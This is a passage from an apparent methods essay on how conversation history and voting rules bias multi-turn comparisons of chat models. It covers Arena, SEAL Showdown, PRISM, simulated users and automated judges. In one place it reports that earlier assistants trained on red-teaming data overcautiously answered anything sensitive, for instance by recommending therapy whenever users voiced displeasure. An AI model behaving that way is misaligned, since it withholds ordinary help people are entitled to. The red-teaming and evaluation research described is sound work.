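Companies also collect per-turn votes to train models, and the continuation rule affects what those models can learn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such votes for its early assistants. Workers saw two replies at every turn, chose one and continued from it. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

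For the helpfulness data, workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues note that helpful conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. The researchers wanted workers to be able to exploit the models fully, which is easier if each harmful reply becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

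This caused trouble in training. A good reply to a harmful request might explain the problem and try to change the person's mind, which Bai and colleagues compare to the work of a hostage negotiator. But after the first turn, the conversations had already continued from the more harmful replies, and the data had no examples of such a sophisticated answer. Many of the earlier models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

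Bai and colleagues believe the collection method contributed to this, but they didn't run the same red-teaming task with the opposite rule. Refusing is also easier to learn than helping, which could produce the same behaviour. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that others continue from the better reply.

Keeping the worse reply would also affect a comparison of models. The calculation is the same as in the earlier examples, except that the next history is flawed if either reply is flawed. For the pair in which A is better after both kinds of history, A's share of wins rises only from 60% to 63%. For the pair in which A recovers badly from mistakes, the share of flawed histories rises from under 2% to about 59%, and A's share of wins falls from 52% to 33%. That might be the right test for someone worried about attackers,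 who also build on whatever harmful reply they get.

Bai and colleagues did use the helpfulness votes to compare models. They had two models each write a reply at every turn and converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are therefore shared-thread scores.

The path of a shared thread also depends on the worker. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers' choices agreed with the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so another person would often have kept the other reply. But the workers' votes did not become much harder to predict as conversations went on. A model trained to predict them was slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later turns, where its accuracy barely changed.

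PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, compares different models only on the opening turn. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. On each later turn, it produced two replies, which the participant also rated.

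Under this rule, the first choice sets the model for the rest of the conversation, and later choices only determine which of its replies the conversation continues from. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. The later pairs of replies were more alike in style and content than the opening answers, and their scores were closer together. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using only the ratings of opening answers. Path dependence cannot affect a first-turn comparison like this one, but the ranking does not measure how the models perform in longer conversations.

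The later ratings can't easily fill that gap, because a model gets them only in conversations where its first response was rated highest. For example, zephyr-7b ranked high when participants chose to discuss something controversial but not when they talked freely, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. The later turns of these two models will therefore tend to cover different topics, which is an instance of the selection problem described in the theory section.

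This problem is easy to overlook when reusing PRISM's data. If every later turn produced two replies, about 56% of the 68,371 rated replies come from later turns. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats all the rated replies as the traffic of a deployed AI system. It records whether each reply answered the opening message and whether the participant chose it. Averaging the ratings by model without separating opening replies from later ones would mix turns in which up to four models competed with turns that only the winner reached.

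## What live leaderboards do

Public leaderboards mix opening votes with later ones, as PRISM's data do, but their users bring their own tasks and leave whenever they like. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in September 2025, instead interrupts an ordinary chat so that the user can judge whether another model's reply would be better.

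### What each model reads in Battle Mode

In Arena's Battle Mode, two anonymous models answer the user's message. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in November 2026, explains that the same two models answer any follow-ups until the user votes. The vote reveals both names, and the software draws new models for the next response. According to Arena's FAQ, this happens even if the user stays in the same chat.

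The help page doesn't specify which history each model receives before the vote. In the original Chatbot Arena software, each model's history contained its own replies, so the conversations before the vote were parallel threads. The current site probably works the same way, because LMArena (2025) released data with two conversations for each vote, one per model. The help page also tells users to vote for the "response" they prefer. Someone who votes after four turns could take "response" to mean the last reply or the whole thread.

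On the original site, the same two models stayed in the conversation after a vote, but later votes didn't count because the models' names were visible. Each conversation could therefore add only one vote to the ranking. After a redesign in May 2025, the site began drawing a new pair of models after each vote and counting every vote in the session. Both new models receive the winning reply, but after a vote of "tie" or "both bad", each receives the reply from its own side of the screen.

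That description dates from July 2025, and Arena's current help pages don't repeat or replace it. The FAQ warns only that earlier context "may not carry over" when users switch between matchups. It is also unclear how much of the winning thread the new models receive if the user voted after several turns. The released records include the messages and replies from all earlier votes in the session, which suggests the models receive more than the last reply.

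If the 2025 rule still applies, Battle Mode starts with parallel threads and switches to a shared thread after the first clear vote. Because it then draws a new pair of models, it is fairer than a shared thread with the same two models throughout, where a weak model repeatedly benefits from one strong rival's replies. In Battle Mode, all models continue from roughly the same pool of winning replies. But there are so many models that one rarely continues from its own reply, so the later votes are weak evidence of own-path performance.

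After a tie, each new model inherits a different reply, so the user's next message may fit only one of the replies, as in parallel threads. This gives one model an advantage unrelated to its own quality. Because the models are drawn at random, the advantage should even out over many votes, but it adds noise to each one.

### Votes after the first

About 70% of the votes in LMArena's data were the first in their session, and the other 30% followed an earlier vote. The share of votes with some conversation history must be higher than 30%, because users can also send follow-ups before their first vote, but LMArena's analysis has no figure for those. A ranking based only on multi-turn votes would therefore combine parallel threads from before the first vote with shared threads from after it. Arena's main text ranking also includes opening votes, and gives each model a single score for opening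 and later votes together.

When LMArena included the later votes, scores fell for all the Gemini models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and rose for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena then checked which model had written the previous winning reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes when that reply came from another Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. LMArena takes this as a sign that Gemini models do better when the earlier replies came from Gemini models. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

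The Gemini result could also come from selection. Sessions where a Gemini reply won the previous vote over-represent users who like Gemini's style and tasks that suit it. Gemini would probably win again in those sessions even if the history had no effect on the models. Drawing a new pair doesn't solve this, because the user and the task stay the same. Selection could also explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise, which LMArena attributes to strength in longer conversations. People who keep going after a vote may bring tasks that Claude handles well.

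Small differences matter because the leading models are close. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead means winning 51% of votes. If 30% of votes follow an earlier one, as in the 2025 data, a change of about 3.5 percentage points in the win rate on those votes would erase the lead. First and fifteenth place were 34 points apart, equivalent to a 55% win rate.

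Arena promises in its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that scores "remain unbiased" however the site chooses which models to compare. To do this, it gives more weight to votes between models that have appeared less often. This reweighting corrects for an uneven mix of opponents but doesn't account for differences in conversation history. The reweighting provides no basis for treating a vote on an opening message differently from a vote between the same two models after ten turns.

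### Battles inside ordinary chats

Arena also collects votes from people who didn't come to compare models. In its Direct mode, a user picks one model and chats with it. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. An Arena help page states that the user returns to the direct chat after voting, but doesn't specify which reply stays in the history.

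Arena began counting these votes in May 2026. They are cast after earlier conversation and tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding than the usual battles. Arena also found that users favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The ranking formula now includes a term for each bias.

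The second bias shows that in live votes, which model wrote the history is linked to which model wins the next comparison, but it doesn't show why. Models may be better at continuing text written by a closely related model, or users may prefer a consistent style. These users also chose the first model themselves, and someone who chose a Claude model may like how Claude models write regardless of the history. Arena doesn't report the size of the advantage.

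### How Showdown compares a rival with the model in use

SEAL Showdown compares a rival's reply with one from the model already in use, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model. Users chat in Scale AI's own app and can switch models at any time. Now and then, the app offers a comparison with a rival, which users can skip before seeing either reply. If they accept, the two replies appear side by side without model names, and users choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names and suggests switching to the winning model, but users can decline.

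The live designs therefore put quite different histories in front of the models:

| Situation | Models compared | History they read | What stays after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Mode, before the first vote | Two drawn at random | Each reads its own replies | The winning reply, or both after a tie |
| Battle Mode, after a clear vote | Two new ones | Both read the winning reply | The same rule again |
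| Battle Mode, after a tie | Two new ones | Each reads the reply from its side of the screen | The same rule again |
| Battle in a direct chat | Two drawn at random | A chat with the model the user chose | Not documented |
| Showdown | The model in use and a rival | A chat written mostly by the model in use | The winning reply, or the in-flow reply after a tie |

Several things favour the in-flow model in Showdown. The user chose it, and it wrote much of the conversation history. She has also been reading its replies for several turns and may recognise it without a name.

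Ties help the in-flow model indirectly. A tie is scored as half a win for each model, but the conversation continues from the in-flow reply. If each model wins 40% of comparisons and the rest are ties, the in-flow reply stays 60% of the time. A rival that wins may also benefit, because it becomes the in-flow model for the next comparison if the user accepts the suggestion to switch. One chat can contain several comparisons, so an early win can affect later votes.

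A model doesn't always gain an advantage from continuing its own conversation. If it has failed to fix a bug three times, the user may welcome anything different.

### Choosing the pairs

If Scale AI simply compared whatever model was in use with a random rival, popular models would get most of the votes. GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular in the app. The software therefore draws a pool of model pairs first, choosing pair a at time t with a probability proportional to

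√(Σ/N) − √(Σ/(N + 1)),

where N is the number of times the pair has met and Σ is the estimated variance of its win rate. The expression is the amount by which one more vote would reduce the standard error. With equal variances, a pair that has met 100 times is about eight times as likely to be drawn as one that has met 400 times. The app then looks for users who are chatting with either model in the pair.

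Scale AI reports that this second step distorts the intended probabilities, but that the comparisons are still spread more evenly than the chats. The roles would be uneven even if every pair of models were compared equally often. If ten times as many people are chatting with GPT-4.1 as with Llama 4 Maverick, and the app picks among them at random, GPT-4.1 will be the in-flow model in about 91% of the comparisons between the two. Unpopular models are therefore mostly compared in conversations that users were already having with more popular ones.

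### What one in-flow term can remove

Scale AI corrects for this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. Written out, the chance that the left reply beats the right one is

P(left wins) = σ(βL − βR + α + δF + γ₁D₁ + γ₂D₂ + γ₃D₃).

βL and βR are the two models' strengths, and α is an intercept that captures any general preference for one side of the screen. F marks the in-flow model. Here it is 1 if that model is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and δ is the average advantage of being in flow. Scale AI doesn't specify its own coding, but using 1 and 0 would give the same predictions, with a different value of α. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are differences in style, discussed below.

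Suppose models A and B are equally strong, being in flow adds δ = 0.2 to either model's log-odds of winning, and nothing else matters. A then wins σ(0.2), or 55%, of votes when it is in flow and 45% when it isn't. If A is more popular and is in flow in 90% of their meetings, it wins 54% overall. A plain Bradley–Terry fit would give A a lead of about 28 Elo points, more than the 19 points that separated the top two models, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1, when Showdown launched. With the in-flow term, the regression attributes the difference to δ and correctly estimates no gap between A and B.

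This works because being in flow helps both models equally. Suppose instead that it adds 0.4 to A's log-odds and nothing to B's, and that each is in flow half the time. A's log-odds of winning are then 0.4 in its own chats and 0 in B's. The regression has to satisfy

βA − βB + δ = 0.4 and βA − βB − δ = 0,

so δ = 0.2 and A gets a lead of 0.2, or about 35 points. The formula fits the votes perfectly, and nothing in them would alert an analyst to the problem.

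Whether those 35 points are an error depends on why A gains. If A is good at building on its own work, someone who uses only A benefits from that skill, so it belongs in a measure of own-path performance. If A's users are just loyal to it, a new user gains nothing. Either explanation could produce the same votes.

Giving each model its own in-flow term would be an improvement. Two models don't provide enough information to estimate both terms, but three or more do if every model is compared with the others in both roles. Such a regression would show which models gain most from being in flow, but not why. A single δ also assumes the same effect at the second turn and the twentieth, whether the history contains good work or a string of mistakes.

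Arena's same-organisation term has the same weakness. If the 2025 Gemini results reflect a real effect of the conversation history, an average correction would be too small for Gemini and too large for models that gain less.

Scale AI publishes neither its estimate of δ nor a ranking without the in-flow term, so readers can't tell how much the correction changed. The company also keeps the votes behind the ranking private, so nobody else can estimate δ. Even a value near zero wouldn't prove that the history is harmless, because the effects of loyal users in some chats and frustrated users in others could cancel out, as gains and losses did in the history-editing experiments.

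### Style in the reply and style in the history

The three D terms in Showdown's formula measure how the two replies differ in length, Markdown formatting, and loading time. Arena had added similar terms for length and formatting to its own regression in 2024. On Showdown, a left-hand reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought.

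With all three terms in the formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The choice of style terms therefore changes Showdown's ranking, but readers can at least see by how much.

These terms only compare the two current replies. In Tian's experiments, described earlier, models taking over a conversation adopted the style of the model before them. If the in-flow model has been writing long, heavily formatted answers, the rival may start doing so too. This shrinks the difference in length, and the rival is judged on a style it might never use in its own conversations. Adjusting for the length of the current replies can't show how the rival would have written without that history.

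### GPT-5 inside and outside the chat

One Showdown result surprised Scale AI. In November 2025, its *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 reported that the reasoning version of the model ranked near the bottom, even though GPT-5 Chat, the version without extended reasoning, shared first place. Among the 22 models listed, GPT-5's rank fell as reasoning effort increased, from 14th at low effort to 19th at medium and 21st at high. The results were similar for coding prompts alone.

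Scale AI asked whether the in-chat setting could explain this. A model that enters someone else's conversation might be at a disadvantage there that it wouldn't have in an ordinary test. The company therefore had annotators write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models. GPT-5 won a majority of its decisive votes against only one of them:

| Opponent | GPT-5's wins, ties excluded | Comparisons |
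|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26% | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 31% | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 34% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35% | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 35% | 79 |
| o3 | 45% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 78 |
| o4-mini | 53% | 55 |

The comparisons in the table add up to 918, although the post gives a total of 846. With about 80 votes per opponent, each figure has a standard error of roughly five points, so the last three results are compatible with a draw.

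The annotators' win rates also agree well with the rankings from live chats. The win rates aren't adjusted for style, so they should be compared with Showdown's ranking before style control, where GPT-5 at medium effort was 18th. The nine models that clearly beat it ranked between 1st and 11th, and the three that roughly drew with it ranked between 17th and 20th. GPT-5's low position is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the histories it had to continue, or from users' loyalty to the model they were already using.

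The experiment is much less informative about the size of the in-flow bias. Scale AI doesn't give GPT-5's win rate against each opponent in live chats, so the bias can't be estimated by subtracting one win rate from the other. The annotators also differed from ordinary users in who they were, what they asked and why they were voting. A bias of five points in either direction could easily go undetected in win rates like these, and it would matter far more for two models near the top than for a model that loses two votes out of three.

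### Who votes, and when

On a live site, users decide when to vote. The Chatbot Arena rules invited them to keep chatting until they could identify a winner, which makes sense for users but makes close contests last longer. Suppose A wins 80% of votes on half of all requests and 50% on the other half, however long the conversation lasts. Users vote straight away on 90% of the first kind, where the difference is easier to see, and on 50% of the second kind. A then wins 69% of the immediate votes but only 55% of the later ones. A's win rate drops because the later votes include a larger share of the second kind of request, not because A gets worse in long conversations.

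Skipping also changes which comparisons are counted. Showdown's users must decide whether to skip before they see the replies, so they can't skip because the two answers are too similar. But they can skip because they are in a hurry, or because the chat is going well and they don't want an interruption. In Arena's direct chats, skipping is one of the voting options, and the ranking excludes those battles. Users who see little difference between the replies may be the most likely to skip, in which case the remaining votes overstate the gap between the models.

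Some users leave early because they are frustrated, and others because they already have what they came for. A conversation that reaches its tenth turn therefore probably involves a longer task or a more patient user than most.

In Showdown, the in-flow advantage can also appear to grow because users who like a model less are more likely to leave it. Suppose 100 people are chatting with model A. Half like its style and choose its reply 60% of the time, and the other half choose it 40% of the time. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second switch models or quit at each turn, about 39 people from the first group and 16 from the second are left after five turns. A's win rate is then 54%, up from 50% among the original 100, even though nobody's taste has changed and the conversation history has had no effect.

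A few very persistent people can also have a large influence. If every vote on Arena had the same 30% chance of leading to another, fewer than two sessions in a million would reach a twelfth vote. The longest session in LMArena's data had 118 votes. For this reason, LMArena counted each session only once when it described what its users ask about, but the ranking counts all the votes. Showdown depends less on such users. About 60% of its participants took part in three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the comparisons.

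LMArena's released data include each vote's session and its place in the sequence, so outside researchers can compare first votes with later ones and check whether the same kinds of task appear in both. But reweighting the votes of people who stayed only helps if those people resemble the ones who left.

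## Recorded conversations and simulated users

Automated tests avoid some of the problems of live leaderboards, because the researcher controls what the user asks and when the conversation ends. One approach replays recorded conversations, so every model gets the same history. The other has a language model play the user and respond to what each model writes, so each conversation can follow its own path. This is useful as long as the simulated user reacts roughly as a person would.

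### A benchmark with both approaches

*MultiTurnRoute* offers both kinds of test, though it evaluates routers and not single models.

Its static track uses 3,996 conversations from two public collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Nine models each answered every user message, with the original replies kept as the conversation history, and an automated judge rated each answer. To test a router, the software gives it the recorded conversation, has it choose a model for the next reply, and looks up that model's rating. The choice doesn't change the user's next message or later ratings. It only affects later costs, because text that a model has already processed is discounted.

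This method needs 45 answers to compare nine models over a five-turn conversation. Testing every possible path would take 9⁵ = 59,049 versions of the conversation, one for each sequence of models, even if the user's messages never changed.

In the live track, all routers start from the same task. A simulated user reads the chosen model's reply and writes the next message or ends the conversation. If the router picks a model that asks a clarifying question, the user can answer it. The judge rates each reply in the context of its own conversation.

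The paper reports no results from the live track, so we don't know whether the two tracks rank routers differently, or by how much. Comparing them directly would also be difficult, because the static track combines quality and cost into one score for each router, while the live track reports them separately. The live track also averages quality over turns, so a router that needs three good replies to finish a job can match the average quality of one that needs a single good reply, although it will probably cost more in total.

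The paper's main experiment combines features of both tracks. It replays the user's recorded messages but puts the replies that the router chose into the history. In two-turn conversations, a router called CSCR, which looks only at the current message, reached a slightly higher peak quality than the paper's router, 0.96 against 0.94. In conversations of eight or more turns, the paper's router led by 0.97 to 0.90. But the longer conversations came from different users with different tasks, so the earlier replies may not have caused this reversal.

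### Borrowing another model's conversation

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared recorded and simulated users, using single models. Its scenarios test whether a model keeps track of changing requirements. In one, a beginner asks for a simple Excel inventory tracker, then requests barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and sales forecasts. Finally, the user asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. To pass, the model has to point out that this is now a much larger project.

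The simulated user works in three steps. A language model notes what the latest reply did and asked, fixed rules decide how the user should respond, and a language model writes the message. Chen and colleagues compared this user with three simpler methods on the same 200 cases:

| Method | User's messages | Earlier replies in the history | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | Recorded | Recorded | 32.5% |
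| Replay | Recorded | The model's own | 35.0% |
| Simulated user | React to the model | The model's own | 36.5% |
| Fixed disclosure | Same facts, from templates | The model's own | 43.5% |

Replay and the simulated user differ by only three cases out of 200, but this is weak evidence that replay is a good substitute, because large changes in individual results can cancel out in the averages. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8% of its failures became passes. When the passing model received the user messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of its passes became failures. The figures rose to 62.5% and 60.4% when the model also received the other model's replies.

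Much of the effect therefore appeared with the user's messages alone. A recording, like a shared follow-up in parallel threads, may contain the user's answer to a question that only the first model asked.

Chance explains little of this if the controls are comparable. When a model reused its own earlier conversation, its result changed in 3.6% of cases with replay and in none when it rewrote only the final reply. But the researchers chose the cross-model pairs because the two models had disagreed, and results on such scenarios may vary more between runs. The cross-model percentages are consistent with a sample of 48 pairs in each direction, which would give each a standard error of about seven points. Sampling error alone would then be too small to explain the gap between 4% and roughly 50%.

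These results also show that a replay can bias a comparison even when every model gets the same messages, because a recording made with model A will tend to pull other models towards A's result. Using recordings from many models would spread this influence more evenly, but it wouldn't show what happens when a user answers the model's own questions.

### OpenAI's evolving safety tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company added simulated users to its safety tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before it released GPT-5.3 Instant. The simulated users are adversarial, and their conversations change in response to the model's replies. OpenAI added them to catch problems that may only emerge in long exchanges, and because its older tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next.

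GPT-5.4 Thinking outperformed earlier models on all the evolving mental health tests. On OpenAI's benchmark of difficult examples from real use, it was roughly level with GPT-5.2 Thinking overall but significantly better on self-harm. The results of the two kinds of test do not clearly conflict.

A disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI changed the scoring at the same time. Its standard tests check only the final reply, while the evolving tests check every reply and report the share that comply with its policies. A conversation with one harmful reply out of ten scores 90% on the evolving tests, but fails the standard tests only if the harmful reply came last.

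For the same release, OpenAI also ran a fixed-history test on ordinary traffic. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply, and estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. The estimate describes how the new model continues the old model's conversations. If GPT-5.4 Thinking handles the early turns of a tense conversation differently, the later turns will also differ, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

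### Whether simulated users react as people do

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The people and the simulators talked to the same assistant, which completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

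Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote, but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o did. When things went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often politely tried another approach. Some of these simulators are now old, but within the study, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic as users.

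The people in this experiment were also acting, so real customers might be even less patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overstated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The assistant's success rate also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Such uneven errors could change the order of the models in a comparison, whereas making every task easier by the same amount would only raise all their scores.

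A simulator's most important property for studying path dependence is whether it responds differently when the assistant's reply changes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. The simulator read the same conversation as the real user and wrote its own next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

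Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Suppose model A correctly challenges its users and model B correctly agrees with them. Going by these figures, user pushback would differ by 12 points with real users but only five with Luna, so Luna would understate how far the conversations diverge. If the models instead differ in how often they wrongly challenge a user, Luna would overstate the divergence, because an error raises Luna's pushback by 28 points and real users' pushback by less than five.

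Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the human difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back about twice as often as people after challenges and more than twice as often after endorsements. All these figures exclude real users who never replied. The challenges and endorsements also came from different conversations, so topic may explain some of the human difference.

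Training on real conversations can make simulators sound more human. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of five people on that person's role-play chats, which included about 1,000 messages they had written. A judge shown a real message beside a simulated one picked the simulated one as human 56% of the time, compared with 18% for an ordinary model told to act as the user. A perfect imitation would score 50%. But the test used real histories and compared single messages, so it doesn't show whether a simulator would react to a different reply as that person would.

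*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers compare models broadly with simulators, repeat a smaller set of tasks with people, and report whether the ranking holds. Researchers studying path dependence should also show people both of the replies that lead to different paths, so they can check the size of the reaction as well as the final ranking.

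### Users who are too clear or too patient

A simulated user that states its requests too clearly can hide the damage done by an early mistake. In the theory section's reversal example, model A gave a sound reply 90% of the time after a clean history but only 20% after a flawed one, while model B did so 85% and 80% of the time. Suppose the simulated user restates the whole request whenever something goes wrong, and this raises A's rate after a flawed history from 20% to 80%. A's chance of winning a vote against B is then 52.5% after a clean history and 50% after a flawed one, so the path hardly matters. With the less helpful user, A's chance of winning after a flawed history was 20%.

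The clearer user also changes which model looks better on its own path. A's replies are now sound 0.8/(0.1 + 0.8) = 89% of the time instead of 67%, while B's are still sound 84% of the time. A would win the test, although B would be better for people who don't restate their requests.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that clarity can noticeably affect the pass rate. The rate was seven points higher with fixed templates than with the simulated user. The templates presented the same planned information, but without omissions or rewording.

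A simulated user who is more patient than real users hides the effect of a flawed first reply. Suppose model A's first reply is flawed in 40% of conversations and model B's in 10%, and both models always fix the problem if the user stays. With a simulated user who never leaves, both finish every task. If half of real users quit after a flawed first reply, A finishes 80% of tasks and B finishes 95%.

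Letting the simulator end the conversation solves the problem only if it leaves for the reasons a real user would. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with a routine offer to continue. Among the assistants, it had the most conversations end with a satisfied user (152) and the most end with the user giving up (47). Across the assistants, such offers were strongly associated with early endings (r = 0.83). *UXBench Pro* warns that this may partly reflect the simulator's stopping rules. A real user might ignore the offer.

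Some simulators also limit how far conversations can diverge. The one in *TurnFlow* follows a planned sequence of aims and brings every conversation to the same final request. It responds the same way to replies that differ in style but have the same effect on the task. This makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out reactions to tone or length that might change the course of real conversations.

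### Running each branch more than once

Two conversations may end differently even if the earlier replies had no effect, as the reruns in the history-editing experiments showed. Suppose a conversation about Dana's party has a 50% chance of success whether it continues from the speech or the question. If a researcher runs each branch once, the two outcomes will differ half the time.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user but runs only one conversation of up to six turns for each model and scenario. Averages over many scenarios can still show which model does better, but it's impossible to tell from a single conversation whether a bad ending came from an early reply or from chance later on.

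To separate the two, a researcher can save the conversation at the branching point and run each branch several times. If the branches truly differ by δ, each run has variance σ² and each branch gets k runs, then the squared difference between the branch averages is, on average,

δ² + 2σ²/k.

The second term is sampling noise, which the researcher can estimate from the spread of runs within each branch. For a task with a 50% success rate, σ² is 0.25, so ten runs per branch give a noise term of 0.05. If the squared differences average 0.09 over many conversations, subtracting the noise term leaves 0.04, which corresponds to a typical path effect of √0.04, or 20 percentage points. Effects in opposite directions cancelled out when Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies, and squaring the differences prevents this.

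Testing whether the branch changes a comparison between two models, A and B, requires running both models from both branches. The path effect is A's lead after the speech minus A's lead after the question. With one run in each of the four combinations and σ² = 0.25, this difference has a variance of 1 for a single conversation, so a standard error of three points requires about 1,000 conversations. Any real variation between conversations increases the number needed.

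The same 4,000 runs could instead cover 100 conversations with ten runs per combination. This would estimate the average path effect less precisely if the effect varies between conversations, but it would give a much better estimate of that variation. A study that only needs the average should therefore use more conversations, with a few repeated runs to measure the noise.

The researcher also has to decide whether the user's later messages can change in response to the models' replies. Replaying recorded messages isolates how the models respond to the conversation history. A simulated user adds reactions to those replies, and running the experiment both ways shows how much these reactions affect the results.

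Zhu and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark, running two conversations for every combination of user, character and model. The two sets of model rankings had correlations of at least 0.959. But the 16 models' overall scores ranged from 55 to 85 out of 100, so the rankings could stay stable even if individual conversations varied a lot.

### Errors made by the judge

An automated judge can also create an apparent path effect or hide a real one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models played a doctor in 200 medical scenarios, with a ninth model as the patient. Each conversation had eight messages, four from each side, which the paper counts as eight turns. The same eight models ranked the conversations at full length and after they were cut to two, four and six turns.

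The study measured self-preference by comparing each model's ranking of its own conversation with the other seven judges' rankings of the same conversation. Because the text was identical, its quality could not explain the difference. Models ranked their own conversations higher than the other judges did, by 0.57 positions at two turns, 0.53 at four, 0.62 at six and 0.61 at eight. This gap did not vary significantly with conversation length (p = 0.17).

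The models' rankings changed far more than that. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first at two turns to last at eight. As a judge, it preferred its own conversations to a rival's 72.6% of the time at two turns but only 29.9% at eight. It ranked them higher than the other judges did at both lengths, by 0.62 positions at two turns and 0.41 at eight. Since it was one of eight judges, this improved its average rank by less than a tenth of a position, far too little to explain the fall.

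The fall doesn't prove path dependence either, because Qwen may be good at opening a consultation but bad at finishing one, whatever came before. Ansari and colleagues generated only one conversation per model and scenario, so they couldn't measure variation between runs. A branching test could compare how well Qwen finishes consultations it began and consultations other models began.

Comparing judges also can't reveal an error they all share. At eight turns, doubling the length of a model's replies was associated with ranking 2.7 places higher. The extra text may have contained useful medical detail, or the judges may simply have liked longer answers. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings with physicians.

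Comparing one model's scores after two histories cancels out a constant bias, but not one that depends on the history. This matters for experiments such as one by Zhu and colleagues, who kept the user's messages fixed and rewrote the earlier replies in five role-play conversations. Compared with the original history, better earlier replies raised the next reply's score by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13.

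If a judge also reads the rewritten history in such a test, it may score the same reply differently after a good history than after a bad one. A researcher can check for this by showing the judge the same reply with each version of the history.

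## Randomising what enters the conversation

A researcher can save a conversation with a simulated user and rerun it from the same point with each reply, but a real user can have each conversation only once. If she continues from the speech for Dana's party, the researcher can't see how she would have answered the clarifying question. A study with real people can still estimate what difference the reply makes if it randomly assigns the reply each person continues from.

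### Why weighting the votes is not enough

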